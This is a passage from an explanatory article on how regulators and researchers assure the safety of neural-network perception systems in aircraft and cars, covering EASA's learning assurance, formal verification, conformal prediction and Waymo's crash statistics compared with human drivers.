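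Besides a good test score, EASA wants quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning limits on how much worse the network could do in operation than in the test. Bezzecchi and colleagues list this as objective LM-04. The European MLEAP research project looked for practical ways to produce such bounds. The developer must also test the network with small changes to its input and under adverse conditions. For the traffic detector, these tests would include sensor noise, blur from turbulence and drops of water on the lens.

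The errors found in testing go to the safety assessment. If the detector often misses gliders against snow, the developer can add images and retrain, exclude snow-covered terrain from the operating conditions, or show that the rest of the system tolerates the misses. After retraining the network to fix failures found in a test set, the developer needs new test data, because the old set is no longer an independent check of the improvement.

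Developers must then move the trained network to the aircraft's computer. To make the network small and fast enough, they often remove connections or store the weights less precisely. With 8-bit numbers covering the range from −1 to 1, for example, a weight of 0.5031 becomes about 0.5039. Millions of these individually harmless changes can together push a faint aircraft's score from just above the detection threshold to just below it. EASA therefore requires developers to document these transformations and show that they do not degrade the network's behaviour.

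Engineers test the converted network again on the flight hardware, checking its accuracy, memory use and speed. Covering a 4,290 by 2,800 pixel image takes at least 54 tiles, so a computer that processes one image per second, one tile at a time, has less than 19 milliseconds per tile. If the manufacturer later changes the hardware or software platform, it has to determine which assurance objectives it must meet again.

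In a final check of the data, independent staff confirm that the developer used each dataset as intended and that the data match the requirements. Conventional system tests complete the process. EASA also expects records that let an engineer trace any version of the network back through its training run to the raw data. After an incident, investigators could use these records to check whether the training set contained anything like the aircraft that the detector missed. This would tell them less than tracing a line of code to a requirement, but they could act on it.

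CoDANN II is good evidence that the process can be specified for a realistic perception system, but weaker evidence that following the process makes the system safe. Employees of EASA and of Daedalean, which makes the detector, wrote the report. The public version omits some confidential details and includes a disclaimer that nothing in the report should create expectations about future certification.

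### EASA's limit, and what it has approved

The main limit on this approach is EASA's initial refusal to accept learned components at level A or B. Issue 02 explains that operating experience with the guidance is still limited, and that EASA does not yet anticipate a way to show compliance with some demanding objectives at the highest levels. For networks trained without labelled examples, EASA would accept only level D. EASA also cautioned that current machine-learning technology may be unable to meet some of its objectives.

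Under this limit, the detector could feed a pilot's display if the safety assessment puts that use at level C or D, but it could not direct an autonomous aircraft. The Issue 02 guidance would not cover autonomous use either, because it applies only to systems that assist a human or work under full human oversight.

The current limit is less clear. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA said the proposal would initially limit the criticality of AI systems and prevent safety-related ones from learning in service, but did not name the permitted levels. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

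In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human present, and to other techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA's announcement does not mention levels A and B. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters, contains the only published hint of a change. It reports that the required assurance level could drop by one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Issue 02 allowed no such reduction for learned components.

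If that account is right, a traffic detector with a proven safety benefit might qualify for level C where the usual analysis would require level B. The autonomous version would not benefit, because the exception excludes failures such as mid-air collisions. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes even this step without more transparency. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions.

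The industry standard that should supply the working detail is late. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE International calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025. That same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. On 2 October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December, according to a reference note in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). EUROCAE does not plan to publish the supporting information until mid-2027.

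Meanwhile, EASA handles applications individually, using special conditions based on the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several manufacturers had applied and that EASA expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, lists the agency's guidance, rule proposals and research, but no approved product. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that act under human oversight, or before 2050 for those that act without it.

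### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA began with individual applications and left general guidance for later. It asks applicants to use the existing rules wherever they work. Where they don't, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution for that product and record it in an issue paper. The FAA also wants to begin with functions that can do little harm, and it sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as ways to gain experience.

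Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, chose a low-risk function for its first application. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. A conventional algorithm can compute this altitude but needs a lot of processing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The function is at level D, the lowest level at which DO-178C requires any evidence.

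Collins sent the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as a notable example of the FAA's route. The agreement covers the method of showing compliance, and a finished product would still need approval.

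The example is also much easier than perception. Because a conventional algorithm exists, Collins can in principle calculate the correct answer for any input and compare it with the network's. Daedalean needs a network because nobody has an algorithm that gives the correct answer for an arbitrary photograph of the sky. For those answers, its engineers depend on human labels or on position data from aircraft that took part in the filming. Cruise altitude also depends on a limited number of flight and weather quantities, whereas a single tile for the traffic detector contains 786,432 colour values. Errors are also less serious in the Collins example, because a missed aircraft can kill people, whereas a poor altitude recommendation wastes fuel.

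Still, the case shows that a regulator can accept evidence about data and training in place of evidence about lines of code. The FAA and EASA differ here mainly in the order of work, since EASA also settles its first applications one at a time, through special conditions. Neither has yet solved the problem for critical functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on a 2021–2024 US research project, names collision avoidance as a promising application but says that how to certify such systems with confidence remains uncertain.

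### The same approach for cars

Carmakers have a comparable set of documents, but in the United States no official has to accept the evidence before a car goes on sale. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as the one Uber's software posed in Tempe.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. For a camera, these might be low sun, a wet road that reflects headlights, or a pedestrian carrying a large box. They then improve the system or restrict its use, and test it in known hazardous scenarios. They must also search for unknown ones, for instance through long test drives and varied simulations. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and finally argues that the system meets it.

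ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for the learned parts. It covers safety requirements for AI components, specifying and checking datasets, testing the trained model, monitoring after release, and the argument that connects the evidence. It therefore overlaps heavily with EASA's W-shaped process. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for material that may later become a standard, and *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) still classes it as an emerging standard.

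Few manufacturers publish the resulting safety cases, so the most complete public example comes from research. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues released it with its full safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023). The system's radar picks out an object on a collision course, and a neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Another component rejects images that differ too much from the training data, so that an unreliable detection does not make the car brake.

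The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. AMLAS has six stages, which cover, in order, the component's role in the system, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the developer states a claim, supplies evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. An outside reviewer can then challenge one claim, such as that the images cover all relevant walking speeds, without having to judge the whole network.

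SMIRK shows that researchers can write a complete argument of this kind and open it to inspection, but it provides little evidence about real traffic. Its operational design domain is minimal, and the same simulator generated the training and test images, so the test could not show how the network handles anything the simulator does not depict.

### The missing failure rate

Critics of learning assurance object that it measures effort rather than safety. Two companies could follow the W-shaped process equally well and produce equally complete records, yet end up with networks that miss aircraft at very different rates. The regulator could not tell from either company's records how often its detector would fail in service.

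The usual reply is that DO-178C does not produce a measured failure rate either. The FAA accepts a rigorous development process for software instead, and no airliner with computerised flight controls could fly if a measured rate were required. This precedent shows that regulators can reasonably accept process evidence in some cases, but not that the evidence is equally strong for a network. Authorities trust the process for conventional software partly because aircraft have flown with such software for decades. Learned components have no comparable record, and EASA cites the lack of operating experience as a reason for its limit.

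Supporters can add that learning assurance does include a measurement, because the developer has to test the network on independent data. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of independent encounters in the test. By a standard statistical rule, a detector that finds every aircraft in 3,000 independent encounters probably misses fewer than one in 1,000 (with 95 per cent confidence). To support a miss rate of one in 10,000, it would have to find every aircraft in about 30,000 encounters. A developer can easily collect 30,000 images, but if they come from 100 encounters, they support little more than a claim of fewer than three misses in 100. These estimates also hold only if future flights resemble the test flights.

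EASA's framework has a separate part for the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain or verify a network, and under NPA 2025-07 operators would have to watch for declining performance in service. Accepting some remaining risk and monitoring performance is reasonable at level C or D, where the consequences of an error are limited, a pilot is usually there to catch it, and each year of use adds to the evidence. Developers cannot safely rely on service use for evidence about a function that must avoid a collision on its own, because they would discover a high miss rate through the accidents that certification should prevent.

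## The case for mathematical guarantees about the network

A test, however large, checks a network only on the images in the test set. Researchers in formal verification want evidence that also covers untested inputs. A network with fixed weights is a fully specified mathematical function, made up of additions, multiplications and simple operations such as max(0, z). Engineers can therefore prove what it can and cannot output, even though they may be unable to explain why a weight has a particular value.

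Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee that holds at a stated rate rather than always. For example, they might guarantee that the true runway lies inside the predicted box in at least 90 per cent of images. Such guarantees need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work for networks of any size.

### A proof worked by hand

In formal verification, a property consists of a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs. It holds if the network gives a permitted output for every input in the set. A program called a verifier, or solver, searches for an input that breaks the property. The search ends when the program finds such an input (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

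A network with two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand. (Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a similar one as their running example.) Let the input x be an object's sideways position in metres, negative to the left of the car's centre line and positive to the right. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂,

so the output y is the object's distance from the centre line. A unit of this max(0, …) form is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

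Suppose x lies between −1 and 2, and the property requires that y never exceed 2.5. A quick method is to carry the ranges through the network. h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y is at most 3. Because this bound is above 2.5, it doesn't show whether the property holds. The bound is too high because it combines the maximums of both units, which no single x can produce together.

Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If x is zero or positive, h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 2. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is at most 1. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range. If the limit were 1.5 instead, x = 1.8 would be a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

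Every ReLU has two cases, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations, a 91-digit number when n is 300. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids extremely long run times in the worst case. Practical verifiers have to rule out most combinations without examining them individually.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics. Its developers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network covered one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

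Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, that aircraft's bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it five times. It also narrows the range of each variable, which determines the case for many ReLUs without a split. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, narrowing often determined the case for all the rest.

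The tests covered ten properties, and the table shows five of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, time ran out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
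| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | Not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the researchers expected retraining to remove it. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Unlike those simulations, the proofs can exclude an error between the tested points.

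But the properties are modest. The one about an aircraft approaching from directly ahead covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying at least 980 and 960 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. A turn at 3 degrees per second would come far too late to prevent a collision, so the proof rules out only obviously wrong advice. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions. Nine years later, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found that researchers had still proved only selected properties of such networks, not that a network agrees with its table everywhere.

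### From five numbers to an image

The ACAS Xu networks only choose the advice. Other equipment measures where the intruder is, so the networks do not process images. This makes the properties easy to write, because "directly ahead" is a range of bearings, whereas "a pedestrian ahead" has no definition in pixel values.

Researchers who verify vision networks therefore usually settle for local robustness. They take one labelled test image, allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε, and use a verifier to prove that the network's answer stays the same. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost identical to the original. A new camera frame from the road will probably not be close enough to any test image for a proof to cover it.

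Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, tracks their progress. It had 25 scored benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 30 in 2026. Each tool now gets 116 seconds per ACAS Xu property, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The best tools combine the two methods from the hand example: they carry bounds through the network on a graphics processor and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, though participants vote on which benchmarks go into that track, and many of the networks are small.

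The benchmark closest to obstacle detection uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, on colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. A property holds if at least one box still marks the same object with a high enough score after any permitted change to the image. Each image has about a hundredth as many values as one tile of Daedalean's traffic detector, which must search at least 54 tiles per picture. Another benchmark uses a full-sized image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change.

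Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The competition includes networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, one such network classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design managed 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks classify well over 95 per cent of the same photographs correctly. A pedestrian detector that lost a similar amount of accuracy would miss more people in ordinary conditions in exchange for a guarantee about faint noise.

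A runway is an easier target than a pedestrian, since there is usually only one in view and its shape is known. *VerifIoU* (2024) tested how far small changes to the image could shift the box that a toy runway detector draws. The verification showed that the detector was unstable when the aircraft was too far away. An engineer could, for instance, switch the detector on later in the approach or retrain it.

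The verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool did so 955 times, the fourth-placed tool 94 times and the winner once. False counterexamples do little harm because running the network exposes them, but a false proof would lead an authority to accept a network with the fault the proof was meant to exclude. The organisers' longer-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that can be checked independently. This is especially important for tools like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI model writing the code. The competition recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but an aviation authority would want stronger evidence.

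A subtler problem is that many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues note that an answer very close to the limit can change depending on how a computer runs the network. A developer would need to verify the version that runs on the aircraft, with its lower-precision weights, and leave some margin for rounding.

### Guarantees from sampled data

Statistical methods avoid the size limit because they don't analyze the network's internals. They use the results on a sample of images to bound the results on future images.

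A generalisation bound is the simplest example. Suppose a network makes errors on a share ê of n test images that its developers did not use in training. If the test images and the future images are independent draws from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error rate ≤ ê + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 paper by engineers at the autonomous-flight company Xwing and a Stanford researcher, describes a vision-landing framework with a test set of 3,488 images. For a sample of that size, the formula adds 2.1 percentage points to the measured error at 95 per cent confidence. But the images come from only nine flights, and if each flight counts as one sample, the formula adds 41 points. Sharper formulas exist for rare errors, but they also need large samples.

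A bound based on the training images alone would let developers do without a separate test set, but it has to account for the fact that training chose the weights to fit those images. In the simplest version, ln(1/δ) grows by the logarithm of the number of networks that training could have produced. For 10 million weights of 8 bits each and the framework's 23,442 real training images, this adds about 34, or 3,400 percentage points, to the measured error rate. The bound is then useless, since an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Researchers have found much tighter bounds, but a held-out test set is more practical for now.

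The Xwing framework replaces such a bound with an estimate of how often the detector fails across its operating conditions. The detector is a network that finds the four corners of the runway in the camera image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and checks that it is plausible. An example hazard analysis put the detector at level C and allowed it to fail on at most one approach in 10,000.

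A sampling program then chooses points in the operational design domain, which the example describes by distance to the runway and glide-slope angle. A simulator renders the view at each point, and the program records whether the detector finds the runway. The program uses these results to fit a simple model of where the detector fails, and uses the model to choose the next points. Finally, it weights each failure region by how often an aircraft would be there. This takes far fewer simulations than random sampling, which would seldom hit a rare failure.

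The authors stopped the example early, after 33 iterations, when the estimated failure rate was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, or about one in 170, which is 58 times the limit. They then showed how an applicant could respond to the shortfall. Restricting the detector to the last two nautical miles would meet the requirement in this example. The applicant could also fly real approaches to check the simulator, and improve the network using only general descriptions of the failures, so that the network does not simply learn the test cases.

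The result is an estimate rather than a proven limit, and it depends on the simulator, the assumed frequency of each condition and the choice of dimensions. If distance and glide slope are the only dimensions, the program cannot find failures caused by wet runways. Still, the estimate covers the whole approach and is in the units of the safety requirement, which is not yet true of any robustness proof for a vision network. Xwing said it was using this work to supplement its FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

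### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also gives a statistical guarantee, but attaches it to each output. The method enlarges each predicted box enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate, instead of estimating how often the boxes are wrong.

Suppose a runway detector's boxes sometimes cut off the left edge of the runway. The developer runs the detector on 99 labelled calibration images that were not used in training, measures how many pixels each box falls short by on the left, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 12 pixels, the software moves the left side of every future box 12 pixels further left. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90 per cent. This is true whatever the network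 and whatever the distribution of its errors.

A box has four sides, so the developer divides the permitted failure rate among them. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, did this for two YOLO detectors they had trained on 11,546 synthetic landing images. They aimed for boxes that contain the whole runway at least 70 per cent of the time, so each side could fail at most 7.5 per cent of the time. The next stage of a landing system crops the image to the box and searches for the runway's corners, so a box that excludes a corner can spoil the position estimate.

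The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9 to 77.1 per cent of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the box. The sides moved outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average. The original detectors scored above 96 out of 100 on the usual measure of overlap, but only about 1 on a stricter version that also requires the box to contain the whole runway. Enlarging the boxes raised the strict score to between 53 and 57.

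A 70 per cent target demonstrates the method, but aviation would need a much higher rate. Achieving the Xwing example's failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 40,000 calibration images just to define a finite margin, and the study's entire test set had 2,315. The margin would have to be at least as large as some of the worst errors in the calibration set, so the resulting box might cover much of the surrounding airfield.

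The method has a more basic limitation for collision avoidance because it only enlarges boxes the detector has drawn. It cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely. A developer can apply the same ranking to the detection threshold, setting it low enough to keep a chosen share of the labelled pedestrians in the calibration set. This would put a statistical limit on missed detections but cause more false alarms, and it would work only where the network gives the person some score above zero.

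The rate is also an average over all images. If 95 per cent of flights are in clear weather and the rest are at dusk, the overall rate reaches 90 per cent when the box contains the runway in 94 per cent of the clear-weather images but only 14 per cent of the dusk images. Separate calibration for dusk would fix this, provided the developer knows that dusk matters and has enough labelled images of it.

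### Pixel noise and the conditions that cause crashes

In the Tempe crash described earlier, the software discarded a pedestrian's tracking history, and in the Tesla cases under investigation, glare, fog or dust had degraded the view. A proof that the network tolerates changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 doesn't address either problem, since slight changes to a few pixels caused none of these crashes.

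Raising ε until it covers such conditions does not work. If a slight turn of the camera shifts the picture by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a white runway marking can go from almost black to almost white. An ε large enough to allow this change in every pixel also allows nearly any pattern of noise, and no useful detector would give the same answer for all of those patterns. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about changes of viewpoint.

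Researchers have replied by describing the change through its physical cause. For a uniform change in lighting, each pixel value x becomes cx + b, with the same contrast c and brightness b across the picture. The verifier then has to cover two unknown numbers instead of thousands of independent ones. *VerifIoU* cites other researchers who verified a network for estimating an aircraft's position during landing against changes in brightness and contrast, and against white noise. However, the two numbers cannot describe the effect of low sun, which saturates one part of the picture and leaves another in shadow.

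Durand and colleagues did the same for camera position. When a camera moves relative to a flat surface such as a runway or a road sign, geometry determines where each point of the surface appears in the new view. Their method calculates upper and lower limits for every pixel as the camera turns or shifts within a given range, and passes these limits to a verifier. As first author of the Xwing framework, Durand had previously rejected formal verifiers as too slow for real aerospace networks.

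The first results were poor. The test case was a classifier that indicates to the pilot whether the runway is visible, and it was not trained to be robust. The verifier could certify its answer for 16 per cent of the test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1 per cent when it rotated by up to 1 degree. For traffic-sign networks, with shifts of up to a metre or rotations of up to 5 degrees, it certified none. A failure to certify does not necessarily mean that the network gave a wrong answer, because the pixel limits also admit some pictures that no camera could take, and 178 of the traffic-sign runs ran out of time.

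Even a robust classifier would need a great many of these proofs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives the operating range for a landing system as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, with roll and yaw of up to 10 degrees either way and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. Dividing this range into steps of 1 degree and 10 centimetres, a distance an airliner on approach covers in less than two thousandths of a second, would give about 170 million combinations. That count leaves out sideways and vertical offsets, the weather and any second runway.

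A more ambitious reply is to verify the camera image and the detector together. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator network draws a picture of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings, and a second network uses the picture to estimate the distance. The verifier treats the two networks as one function and checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance. It therefore has only a few meaningful inputs to cover, as in ACAS Xu. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and somebody would still have to show that these include what a real camera records in rain or at dusk.

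*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) works in the other direction, from an image to a set of positions and orientations guaranteed to include the true one. In simulated landings with images of 200 by 200 pixels, the set included the true position and orientation in all 100 trials. The set is less precise far from the runway, because many positions there look alike.

These replies are strongest for runways, road markings and signs, whose geometry engineers know in advance. Durand and colleagues assume a flat surface and an unobstructed view. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van breaks both assumptions, and no proof about camera position yet covers such a scene.

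### When new images differ from the calibration data

Statistical guarantees have the opposite weakness. They can cover an entire approach or city, but only while new images come from the same source as the calibration images. Zouzou and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector in summer and obtains a margin of 12 pixels. If low winter sun makes the detector cut 30 pixels off the runway, the software still adds only 12. The developer can't tell from the calculation that the guarantee no longer holds, because distribution shift changes neither the formula nor the stored margin.

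One answer is to build some tolerance into the guarantee. Zouzou and colleagues cite work on networks that limit how much the output can change for a given change in input, which lets developers calculate margins that remain valid under disturbances of a limited size. This combines the statistical method with a robustness proof, so the developer still has to state in advance which disturbances the guarantee covers and how large they may be.

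Another option is to have a monitor detect unusual inputs during operation and reject the network's output, which makes safety depend partly on the monitor. Operators can also recalibrate with recent images, which restores the guarantee for the new conditions. But they first have to collect and label enough of those images, and until then the aircraft or car runs with margins that may be too small.

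## The case for judging the whole vehicle by its safety record

Supporters of the third view would judge a vehicle by how often it crashes, which is what the public cares about, rather than by proofs or statistical margins for its network. They argue that if a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles and injured far fewer people than human drivers would have, it matters little that nobody can explain the network's weights. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the US Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive that the technology should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by a single viral video.

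Whole-vehicle evidence also covers faults that a test of the network alone would miss. In Tempe, a test of detection alone would not have shown that the tracking software lost Herzberg's earlier positions. But a new vehicle has no record, so its developer first has to argue that it is safe enough, usually in a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), and then check that argument against what happens on the road.

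### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes the most data. On 24 September 2026 it announced results for the 271.3 million driverless miles (about 437 million km) its vehicles had travelled by the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires every operator to file. Waymo's Safety Impact page counts any crash in which something touched the Waymo car, regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, Waymo's analysts use police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Multiplying the benchmark rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes expected from human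 drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |
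| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |

(The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals follow from the counts by the exact Poisson method, a standard one for rare events, and treat the benchmark as exact.)

The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Its interval is therefore wide, but even the lower end is a large improvement. The rate of rear-end crashes improved least, and these crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

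The peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Waymo's vehicles had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than among human drivers. The lead authors work for Waymo, but outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

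The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made an independent count. Its researchers read the operators' crash descriptions and judged which crashes were serious enough to need a police report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that they found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68 per cent lower, with an interval of about 60 to 76 per cent by the same Poisson method.

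The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026) reports that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. The first figure is the study's most informative one about perception, because a car that fails to detect a stopped lorry runs into it, whereas being hit from behind depends largely on the other driver. The low striking rate doesn't show that the network rarely misses anything, since a radar, a tracker or luck may have made up for the misses. On the third view, this hardly matters provided that the whole vehicle keeps avoiding crashes.

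### Disputes over the human benchmark

The average driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If, for illustration, they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64 per cent lower than theirs, compared with 82 per cent lower than the average driver's. Both figures include a correction for unreported crashes. Without it, Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent below the average driver's and about 48 per cent below that of sober, attentive drivers.

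Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the average vehicle and 90 per cent fewer than recent models, so the fact that newer cars are safer explains little of the gap. The study was still under peer review when Waymo described it.

A robotaxi often has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on the federal crash files, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28 per cent caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of human-driven ones. The figure for driverless crashes was 44 per cent when the car was occupied, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes fell by as much as its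 injury crashes. This is a good answer for crashes between vehicles, but it isn't relevant to pedestrians, whose injuries don't depend on whether the car has passengers.

Jang also found a weakness in the crash descriptions, which the operators write themselves. Data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that classified the crashes from the text alone identified only seven of them, because it tended to reproduce the operator's account. Human readers may do better, but any study that relies on these descriptions risks the same error. When Jang used the contact data instead, the automated car struck another vehicle in about one serious rear-end crash for every eight in which it was struck. Among human drivers, the ratio was one to one.

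The results depend heavily on location. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a small change in how analysts weight the districts could change the result. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different years, so both may be right. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

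This evidence does not cover all roads and conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, the cities it covers have no appreciable snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Crash counts also omit dangerous behaviour that does not lead to a crash. For example, Waymo's closed-lane incidents would not have raised its crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways.

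### What Tesla publishes

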